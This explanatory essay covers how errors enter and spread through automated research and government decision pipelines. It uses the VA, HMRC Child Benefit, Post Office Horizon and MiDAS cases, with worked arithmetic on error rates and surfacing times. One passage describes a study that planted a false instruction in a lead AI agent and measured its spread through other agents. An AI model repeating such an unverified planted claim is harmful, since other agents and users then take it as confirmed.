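# Detecting and Correcting Errors in Automated Research and Institutional Decisions

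## Automated pipelines, their errors and the dates that matter

An automated pipeline is a chain of software, fixed rules and AI models in which the output of each step becomes the input of the next. The final output is a research result or an official decision, such as an estimate in a published paper or a letter refusing a benefit. Errors in a pipeline can be hard to find because few people see the intermediate steps. The same fault can recur in every case of a certain type until someone notices it. The methods for finding and repairing these errors come from software testing, statistics, public audit and the study of reproducibility in science.

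Public bodies and laboratories are handing more work to such chains. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes US states that are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for food benefits for likely mistakes before any money goes out. The states want to avoid the federal penalties they face if their programmes make too many wrong payments. In research, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) a short statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they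 do not vouch for the rest. They point out that publication systems assume an author has checked a result before anybody else reads it, which had not happened here.

### Two pipelines

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that turns a broad topic into a finished machine learning paper. A language model proposes ideas in a field the user names and drops those that a literature search finds too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the code for an experiment, takes notes on the results, plots them, and writes the paper from the notes and plots. Another AI component reviews the text. If the code mistakenly leaves out a tenth of the data, the wrong result passes into the notes, plots and text, and no later step has to go back to the data. People still chose which of the system's outputs to submit to a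 workshop. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left even the choice of question to the AI.

Since May 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has automated some decisions on monthly payments to the survivors of veterans who died of a service-related cause. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), software extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies predefined rules to them. If a claim meets every rule, the system grants it, authorizes the payment and produces the decision and the letter, in some cases with no human involvement at any stage. Claims that the system cannot grant go to staff.

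### What makes a pipeline opaque

A model or rule system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot tell why it produced an output. The cause may be complexity, secrecy or missing records. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) divides the causes slightly differently, into deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Technical illiteracy belongs on her list because opacity depends on the reader. For example, a programmer can follow code that means nothing to a claimant.

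A decision made by fixed rules may be as opaque to the person who receives it as one made by a neural network, whose output results from arithmetic on a very large number of learned values. The survivors' pipeline uses ordinary written rules, which the officials who wrote them can look up. Yet most of its decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out other documents that the system may have used, so a survivor could not reconstruct the reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects benefit claims for review, and that it keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Claimants would know just as little about those criteria if the department used a simple checklist and kept it secret.

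### Four ways in which an error enters

The simplest kind of error is wrong input data. Every step of the pipeline works as designed, but a death certificate has the wrong date or a laboratory instrument has drifted. The National Academies' *Automated Research Workflows for Accelerated Discovery* (2022) warns that automation can amplify small errors in a data set when the output of one experiment determines the next.

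Some errors come from faulty instructions. In the veterans' pipelines, pension staff write the rules and a separate technology office turns them into code, so either the rule or the code can be wrong. A rule can also be right when written and become wrong later. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) traced some wrongly processed burial transportation benefits to late system updates. MeriTalk, a news outlet, reports the review's wider estimate, based on a sample of 150 claims, that 10,300 of 12,500 automated claims contained an error and about 2,000 of these led to underpayments.

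This can happen even with simple instructions. The Dayton Daily News article *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* describes a calculator that set monthly compensation too low for certain complex illnesses and injuries. The inspectors did not base their findings on identified claims from individual veterans, so the findings are better evidence about the calculator than about how many people lost money.

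Wrong model output is an error in which the data are right and the code runs as written, but an AI model gives a false answer. For example, a program makes this kind of error if it reads a clear "1971" on a certificate as "1977". If the certificate itself has the wrong year, that is an input error. In practice, people often dispute which kind of error occurred. In December 2021, the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers records and summarizes medical evidence. Employees have complained that it routinely misses key details in documents. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department's count of errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The department says there is no evidence that the tool is the cause.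 The count alone does not establish whether it is, because more claims or stricter reviewers would also raise the number.

A correct output can also lead to a wrong decision if somebody uses it for a purpose it does not fit. The British model is meant to pick out claims that may deserve a second look, and the department says that its staff will always make the decision. If a busy office began to treat selection as proof of an overpayment, its decisions would be wrong even if the model worked as designed. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, finds that only 21 percent of such reviews identify a payment error. That figure covers reviews in general, not the model on trial, but at that rate the reviews of roughly four in five people selected would find no error to justify a cut. The same problem can arise in research. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer predicts whether a conference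 would accept a paper, and even an accurate prediction does not show that the code computed the right thing.

### An invented agency

A fictional benefits office makes the arithmetic of errors easier to follow. The office decides 10,000 claims a month in three steps. First, a reading program copies facts from the claim form and its attachments into a database. A set of rules then determines whether the claimant qualifies, and for how much. Finally, a letter program writes to the claimant and orders any payment.

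One faulty rule counts a one-off payment, such as a tax refund, as regular monthly income. As a result, 200 people a month who qualify for the benefit are refused it, which is 2 percent of all decisions. The other 9,800 decisions are correct, except in calculations that use a different assumption.

The agency's faulty rule is a systematic error, i.e., a fault that gives the same wrong output whenever the same conditions occur. An occasional slip has no such regularity: a clerk skips a line late in the afternoon, and would probably have read it in the morning. Suppose that clerks decided the 10,000 claims instead and also got 2 percent wrong, through slips that fall on claims at random. The monthly total would again be 200. Now let a second clerk, working separately and equally prone to slips, decide every claim afresh. Both clerks would be wrong on only

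0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

of the claims, or about 4 in 10,000. The remaining 196 or so of the first clerk's errors would show up as disagreements. Running the agency's rule a second time gives the same 200 refusals and no disagreement at all.

Real clerks' errors are less independent than this. Two clerks using the same unclear manual may well make the same mistake, and then the error is systematic even without a machine. An AI model's errors can fall between independent and systematic, e.g., when it misreads a certain kind of form on some runs but not on others.

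### Five dates

Any figure for how long an error lasted depends on a start date and an end date, and people who give different figures for the same case have often chosen different start dates. Defining five dates removes most of the ambiguity. The right-hand column of the table gives these dates for the example agency.

| Date | Meaning | Example agency |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ Introduced | The fault enters the pipeline | 1 February: staff load the new rule |
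| t₂ First wrong output | The fault changes a result or decision for the first time | 1 March: the rule takes effect and the first wrong refusal goes out |
| t₃ First signal | A complaint, test result or odd figure points to the error, whether or not anyone acts on it | 1 June: a claimant complains about the tax refund |
| t₄ Acknowledged | Someone able to act accepts that the output is wrong | 1 November: the head of claims agrees |
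| t₅ Corrected | Staff have repaired the affected outputs | 1 February of the next year: the last claimant receives the missing money |

Two durations follow from these dates:

surfacing time = t₄ − t₂

correction time = t₅ − t₄

Surfacing time runs from the first wrong output until someone able to act acknowledges the error. Correction time runs from that acknowledgement until the affected outputs have all been repaired. The example agency has a surfacing time of eight months and a correction time of three.

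Surfacing time can be split into (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃). At the agency, nothing pointed to the error for the first three months, and then a complaint sat on file for five months without effect. Better detection shortens the first period, and a better response to complaints shortens the second. The interval from t₁ to t₂ harms nobody, but it matters to an investigator, who may have to look for the cause among changes made before the first wrong decision.

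After the agency's staff repair the faulty rule, they still have to correct the refusals it produced. If they switch the rule off on the day of the acknowledgement, there are 8 × 200 = 1,600 refusals to correct. If they take another month to switch it off, there are 200 more, although the surfacing time is the same. For a research result, the affected outputs include the paper and any later analysis that used a number from it.

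Actual cases do not always follow the order in the table. In April 2020, the month before the Department of Veterans Affairs began to phase in its survivors' pipeline, an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate instead of all the evidence. The responsible office considered that the decision and the letter together satisfied the law and took no action, and the department closed the report within the month. Department staff agreed with the inspectors' finding on this point in March 2025. The first signal therefore came before regular use began, and surfacing took almost five years, counting from May 2020. A signal that officials see and dismiss does not count as an acknowledgement. If it did, the surfacing time here would be close to zero, even though inspectors still found a similar error in November 2025.

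Some possible errors have a first signal but no acknowledgement. In Automated Decision Support, the employees say there is an error and the department says there isn't. There is a surfacing time to measure only if the employees are right, in which case it is still running.

### The checks

Different checks supply different dates and detect different kinds of error. A pipeline's log records its inputs, versions, intermediate steps and outputs as it runs. Without a log, an investigator can often only guess at t₁ and t₂. A re-run repeats the same code on the same data to see whether the same result appears. The National Academies call this property reproducibility and ask for consistent results, not identical ones, because some parallel computations give slightly different numbers each time. In an independent rebuild, somebody rewrites the analysis or rule from its description, without the original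 code, and compares the outputs. Replication tests the same claim on new data.

A sensitivity test changes an input, assumption or setting to see how much the result changes. In a decision audit, staff decide a random sample of cases afresh from the evidence and compare their answers with the pipeline's. Reviewers, complainants and people who appeal can provide the first outside sign of an error, but automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes reviewers less reliable than their number suggests. An AI checker is a model that searches a pipeline's text, code or data for errors, and what it can find depends on what it is given. In a trial with 936 AI research agents, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, running the code and data caught flaws that AI review of the text alone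 had missed.

The look-back follows the acknowledgement. It is a search through past outputs for every case the error affected. The example agency would have to find all 1,600 refusals, including those of people who never complained.

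## How one error reaches many decisions

One faulty rule produced all 1,600 of the refusals that the example agency has to find. This kind of repetition is the simplest way for an error to spread. Errors can also build up over the steps of a pipeline, or get through because someone has removed the check that used to stop them. A wrong output can also become evidence in another pipeline, where people may not know how it was produced.

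### The same people every month

The agency's rule produces as many errors in a month as clerks who slip at random, but the results differ when people reapply. Suppose all 200 people wrongly refused in March reapply in April. On average, the clerks wrongly refuse 200 × 0.02 = 4 of them again, and probably none if those four reapply in May. An agency following the rule refuses all 200 in both months, as long as the tax refund still falls within the period the form covers.

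When two clerks disagree about a claim, a third can settle it. If three clerks decide every claim separately and the majority view stands, the result is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same claim:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 12 claims in 10,000, against 200 for the rule, however often it runs.

An overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose that 250 of the agency's monthly claims include a one-off payment and that the rule wrongly refuses 200 of them. The error rate in that group is 80 percent, but a manager who looks only at the total sees 2 percent, the same as for the clerks. A systematic error is easier to stop once found, however, because the agency can prevent all future wrong refusals by changing one rule, whereas random slips have no single cause to remove. In research, a similar error is a mistake in a procedure that many teams use,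 such as data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data.

### Errors that add up along the chain

Now suppose that the agency has no faulty rule, but that each of its three steps (the reading program, the rules and the letter program) independently goes wrong on 2 percent of claims. A claim comes out right only if all three steps are right, which happens with probability 0.98³. The share of wrong outcomes is

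1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588

or about 5.9 percent, which is 588 claims a month. In general, n steps with error rate p give 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten steps at 2 percent give 18 percent, and fifty steps give 64 percent.

The formula assumes that any error spoils the final result, that no later step repairs it, and that the errors are independent. With three steps, independence hardly affects the total. The share of wrong outcomes ranges from 2 percent, if the errors always fall on the same claims, to 6 percent, if they never do. With fifty steps the range is 2 to 100 percent, so the 64 percent figure means little unless somebody has checked how much the errors overlap.

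Errors at different steps are often not independent, because they share a cause. A blurred scan may lead to mistakes by both the program that reads the form and the program that checks the reading. If the agency uses the same AI model for both steps, they will probably misread the same forms, and even different models make some of the same mistakes. When errors overlap in this way, fewer outcomes are wrong in total, but the later step is a poor check on the earlier one. An early error can also cause a later one. If the reading program copies a birth year of 1971 as 2017, the rules may treat the claimant as a child.

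### Errors between cooperating AI agents

Groups of AI agents raise the same question, because one agent's answer may become another's input. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem about agents that work on separate subtasks before a final program combines their answers. It defines error amplification as the probability that the group fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails. If the agents' errors are independent and one uncorrected error is enough to spoil the result, amplification cannot exceed the number of agents. Three agents that each have a 2 percent error rate come close to that limit, because the group fails 5.88 percent of the time, or 2.94 times as often as a single agent. If a central agent checks their work and catches three quarters of the errors, the error rate on each subtask falls to 0.5 percent and the group fails about 1.5 percent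 of the time, which is less often than a single unchecked agent fails on its one subtask.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens in practice. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them;
- centralized teams, in which one agent directs and checks the others;
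- decentralized teams, in which the agents debate with one another;
- hybrid teams, which have both a central agent and some direct exchange.

The researchers ran 260 configurations of models, team types and tasks. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

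The researchers report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 7.8 for decentralized ones. The figure of 17.2 is what they call a trace-level measure, an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high. The researchers put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing each type of team's average failure rate in their results by that of single agents gives 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams.

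*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures next to its theorem, but the theorem is about failure rates. A value of 17.2 would exceed the theorem's limit, because the teams in the main comparison had at most four agents.

The trace-level measure also had no statistically significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. Their counts of particular errors are better evidence that checking helps. In 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, single agents left out information they had already established, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams. Independent agents did no better than single ones, at 24.1 percent. But checking can also introduce errors that a single agent cannot make. Hybrid teams misunderstood one another or lost track of shared information in 12.4 percent of cases. The type of task mattered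 more than any of this. Centralized teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50 percent worse on a planning game in which each move depends on the last. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer ones.

When agents read one another's messages, their errors are no longer independent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted an error in the instructions of a group's first agent and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In groups that worked as a chain, the share rose in steps as the error passed from one agent to the next.

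The paper's model assumes that each additional mention of an error makes an agent more likely to believe it. Suppose a single mention persuades an agent with probability 0.3. If two colleagues mention the error, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and with three, to about 0.66. Giving weight to repetition would be sensible if each colleague had checked the claim, but they had all got it, directly or indirectly, from the same planted sentence. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment measures how an error spreads, not how often agents make one.

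### A missing check: Child Benefit in the UK

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Recipients generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after the family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families using travel records from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

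These records come mainly from details that airlines and other operators send before departure, so they show who intended to travel. A family that cancels a holiday at the last minute may appear to have left. In the first two stages of the exercise, HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry might appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that it could not determine where someone lived from the records alone.

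HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and left the claim alone if the person still had a job in the UK. This removed 12 percent of the cases. After a few other exclusions, HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

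HMRC changed the process before the first full rollout, which began in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the employment check too complicated for their temporary replacements. At a workshop in May 2025, employees decided to move the check to the end of the enquiry, when the claimant would already have lost the payments. They also introduced a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area.

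Another change was an accident. The travel data now covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing had looked unusual.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the two stages as follows, with results as of April 2026.

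| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of travel data | 12 months | 5 years |
| Employment check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

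The travel data had been unreliable in the pilot as well. HMRC cleared 1,938 people in the pilot, and the employment check identified 527 of them, more than a quarter, before they received a letter or lost any money. The pilot's good result therefore depended partly on this early check. The rollout no longer started with it, so all 5,327 people whom the check eventually cleared had their payments stopped first.

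However, the missing check does not explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54 to 38 percent. The National Audit Office includes people cleared by the employment check in the totals for both stages, so moving the check should not by itself change the percentage. HMRC thinks the share fell because it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It adds that the employment check used in the rollout was less strict. The longer period of travel data may also have contributed, since it could bring in people who had been away years earlier and had since returned. It also increased the risk of investigating claims for children born after the absence. The published results are not enough to separate these possible causes.

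People in Northern Ireland were especially likely to lose payments by mistake. Someone who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border appeared to have stayed abroad. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them (90 percent) eligible. The figure across the whole rollout was about 61 percent.

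### The pause, the restart and HMRC's defence

In October 2025, calls from claimants increased, and the press and members of Parliament began to raise cases. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler employment check and had reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in the second half of April. HMRC again checks employment first, and claimants have at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. The travel data now includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. At first, a separate team checked the handling of every case.

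Marks accepts that HMRC made errors in its first use of the data, but he defends the exercise overall. By July 2026 the exercise had identified about 9,300 people who were receiving money they were not entitled to. HMRC also backdated the payments of those it found eligible. Before the rollout, HMRC had argued that any check of high-risk cases will include some eligible people, and that the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. This is a reasonable argument for the pilot but a weaker one for the rollout, in which HMRC suspended payments to thousands of people whose employment records it already had.

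HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff made each decision to suspend payments. This differs from the veterans' pipeline, which can decide a claim with no human involvement. But HMRC's staff were acting on a list from a data match, and they no longer checked the one source that had corrected many of the match's mistakes.

After the pilot, HMRC estimated that the exercise would save £366 million over the five years to 2029-30, before costs. With some smaller projects included, it expected to save about £14 for every £1 spent. It had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year but now estimates £60 million from the first rollout. Marks expects the longer-term estimate to fall too, though he gives no new figure. To limit the loss, he proposes searching a longer period of travel data, this time with a safeguard for people whose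 absence came before their claim.

### Why the published figures differ

Press reports gave a higher share of mistaken Child Benefit suspensions than the National Audit Office, whose figure for April 2026 was 59 percent. Particle.news' *HMRC Admits 71% of Child Benefit Suspensions Were Wrong* uses figures that HMRC gave to members of Parliament: 17,048 of the 23,794 claims were legitimate, about 1,109 were not, and roughly 5,600 were still under review. Laleye (2025), in *HMRC warning*, reports a ministerial answer that put the number of eligible claimants at 14,994, or 63 percent, on 30 November 2025. The latest count from Marks, for July 2026, is about 14,400 people, or 61 percent of closed cases.

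All these percentages refer to the same group of enquiries, so the disagreement is about how many people were eligible. The number counted as eligible fell from 17,048 to about 14,400 even though HMRC had closed more cases in the meantime. HMRC seems either to have first counted some people as legitimate before it had finished checking them, or to have changed its definition. Marks's letter does not reconcile the numbers. Its table gives only 10,800 confirmed eligible claimants for November 2025, about 4,200 fewer than the ministerial answer for the end of that month.

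The press reports gave different numbers depending on when they appeared. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* refers to more than 17,000 families. The Detail's later article on the restart, *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, gives around 13,700, which matches HMRC's count for February 2026.

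The lowest figure comes from a National Audit Office press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, which refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended without warning. This probably includes the 8,829 people HMRC found eligible after an enquiry but leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the employment check. Those 5,327 had also lost their payments, so the total of 14,156 is a better estimate, although the employment check was less strict and may have cleared a few people who were not eligible.

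Early percentages can be misleading even when every count is correct. Ineligible people made up 8 percent of the closed cases in November 2025 and 39 percent in July 2026. HMRC cleared most eligible claimants within weeks but completed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. Anyone who relied on the November percentage would have concluded that HMRC was wrong about more than nine people in ten. The first results of the restart need the same caution. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, but by late July HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100.

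### Output that becomes evidence

Suppose a housing office uses the example agency's income figures to set rents. Some of the people the agency wrongly refuses may then also pay too much rent. An investigator who compares the two offices' files will find the same income in both and may take this as confirmation, although both figures come from one faulty rule. Research can spread errors the same way, for example when medical guidelines rely on trials that journals later retract.

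A 2026 dispute in Australia concerned the references in a report on age verification. Australian law requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The government paid the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation, to run a trial of technology that platforms could use to check ages. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* describes the findings as part of a broad evidence base for the official guidance to platforms. A mistake in the report could therefore influence the guidance and, through it, how platforms treat their users.

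The Guardian reported that one section of the report linked to academic articles that do not exist. The report's authors acknowledged using ChatGPT in editing but denied that AI had invented any references, according to AInauten's *Report supporting Australia’s teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations*, which reproduces the opening of the Guardian story. Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers* adds that the Guardian found four citations that named ChatGPT as their source.

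Tony Allen, the organisation's executive director, told Biometric Update that only three citations were in question and all three were human errors. One had an incorrect identification number, one named the wrong author, and one was missing part of its link. He says the cited works are real and his organisation will add a correction. The government called the errors a "handful" in 26 pages of citations. Senator Fatima Payman, who opposes the government's approach, rejects an earlier explanation that the links had worked when the government received the report. She wants an apology and a refund.

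If a link contains ChatGPT's name, someone probably found the source through ChatGPT, but the source may well be genuine. Allen's explanations are plausible for mistakes in references to real articles, but they would not explain references to articles that don't exist. The planned correction should therefore settle much of the dispute if it identifies each work. Even if some of the references are false, the damage may be small, because the trial tested the technology directly and a bad reference in the background reading need not have changed the results or the guidance.

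A separate Guardian investigation found references to non-existent studies in submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries, and some of this material reached committee reports, according to the Italian news agency AGI (*Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA*, 2026). One submission, to an inquiry into domestic violence and suicide, cited an invented paper by Divna Haslam, a real psychologist at the University of Queensland, and misrepresented her team's findings. Drilldown Reports, the firm that wrote the submission, had used AI in its research. It told the Guardian that it discovered the errors after the deadline for corrections and that the mistake was human.

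Searching for an invented paper used to show that it did not exist. AGI reports that Google's AI summary now sometimes describes such a paper as if it were real, and that in some cases both the summary and ChatGPT cite the parliamentary submission as their source. A committee clerk who searches for the paper may therefore find the original false reference and take it as proof that the paper exists.

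## How long errors take to surface, with and without automation

An invented reference can stay in a parliamentary report until someone looks for the paper. There are few good figures on how long such errors take to surface, so it is hard to tell whether automation makes them last longer. None of the reviews described below measured this for the same kind of decision with and without automation. The evidence consists of separate cases, some from automated systems and some from human work.

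### Why surfacing times are hard to measure

An undiscovered error has no acknowledgement date, so every average of surfacing times leaves it out. Suppose ten errors begin in the same month, and five will surface after one year and the other five after ten. A researcher who collects cases three years later finds only the first five and calculates an average of one year, when the true average is 5.5 years.

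The start date is often missing too. Investigators usually examine decisions from a fixed period, such as a calendar year, so the oldest error they find may not be the first one made. A surfacing time measured from that period is therefore a minimum.

Famous cases bias the average upward, because newspapers and public inquiries tend to take up errors that went on for years and harmed many people. The two long cases below and Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme became well known this way. An office that finds a faulty rule after two weeks and repays everyone rarely attracts attention. There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel out the opposite one from undiscovered errors. Random audits avoid part of the problem, because auditors choose which decisions to check before they know which are wrong.

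Most people harmed by an error also wait less time than the error takes to surface. At the example agency, the first person wrongly refused waited eight months for the acknowledgement, and the last waited a few days. With 200 refusals every month, the average wait was about four months.

### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, relies on self-employed subpostmasters to run most of its branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that used the sales and payments staff entered to calculate how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Software faults could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing.

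The first press report came ten years later, in May 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven subpostmasters. By September, a group of subpostmasters had formed to campaign together. In 2015 the Post Office ended its mediation scheme and dismissed Second Sight, a forensic firm that had been investigating the complaints. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame. The High Court ruled against the Post Office in December 2019.

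If the judgment counts as the acknowledgement, Horizon's errors took about 20 years to surface. The first press report appeared more than ten years before the judgment, but the convictions made people less likely to believe the report. A passage quoted in infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* describes how each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, although the court had assumed Horizon's data were correct when it convicted the defendant.

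Correction is still going on. In May 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions, but officials then had to identify the people affected. By 23 October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases, identified 611 people with quashed convictions and written to 574 of them, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports about £1.73 billion in compensation to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026. The scheme for people with overturned convictions will accept new submissions until 31 July 2027.

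The Horizon case also exposed an older error. In the 1990s some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and the Post Office also prosecuted people over shortfalls it recorded. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that the software had caused shortfalls for which users were blamed. Flinders, in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, reports that campaigners know of 29 prosecutions and that no court had overturned a Capture conviction by early 2026. Patricia Owen, one of those convicted, received a suspended sentence in 1998 and died in 2003. Without the interest in Horizon, the problems with Capture might never have been acknowledged.

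### The presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence made Horizon harder to challenge. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, soon after Horizon was introduced. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rests on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

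The presumption can in principle be easy to defeat. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that once a defendant produces even a little evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is sound. But that evidence is hard to get, because the faults in an accounting system show up in its error logs, which belong to the organization that runs it. A subpostmaster who does not know what went wrong can hardly say which log to ask for, and without the log has no evidence against the presumption. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note, concludes that the challenge is often insurmountable when a large institution operates the system.

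A speaker in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, states that the Post Office disclosed no error logs for 18 years before 2019. Some defendants did ask for material about the computer system, including Seema Misra, whose lawyers made several requests before her conviction.

In a statement reported by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It doubted that changing the presumption would give further protection and was concerned that requiring extra proof could slow down trials. infolaw accepts that poor disclosure was part of the cause.

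However, the two explanations are connected. Under the presumption, an organization that withholds its error logs wins, because the defendant has nothing to show the court. If the organization had to prove that its system was reliable, withholding the logs would weaken its own case. Changing the burden of proof would help only if courts asked for more than a routine statement that the system was working, so the ministry is right that the change would not be enough by itself.

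An attempt to abolish the presumption failed in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of the amendment, proposed by Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer. The amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, supported the amendment and cited a letter from the minister on other countries' rules. In France, for example, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal trials in such countries had not come to a halt.

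Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but called the position that remains an "absurdity", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament, and left the presumption in place.

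### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims in October 2013. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

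For almost two years, MiDAS made fraud findings without active human oversight. The Detroit Free Press obtained state records that point to a fault in how the system imported data, which meant it often accused people based on incomplete information. According to the newspaper's article in Government Technology, officials should have known about the problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped using the system without human intervention.

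The appeals were another possible signal. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015. This figure includes disputes unrelated to fraud, in which judges sided with the agency only 21 percent of the time. The same article describes lawyers and claimants travelling to fraud hearings only to see the case dismissed. A dismissal ended the accusation against one person but did not require anyone to ask why MiDAS had produced it.

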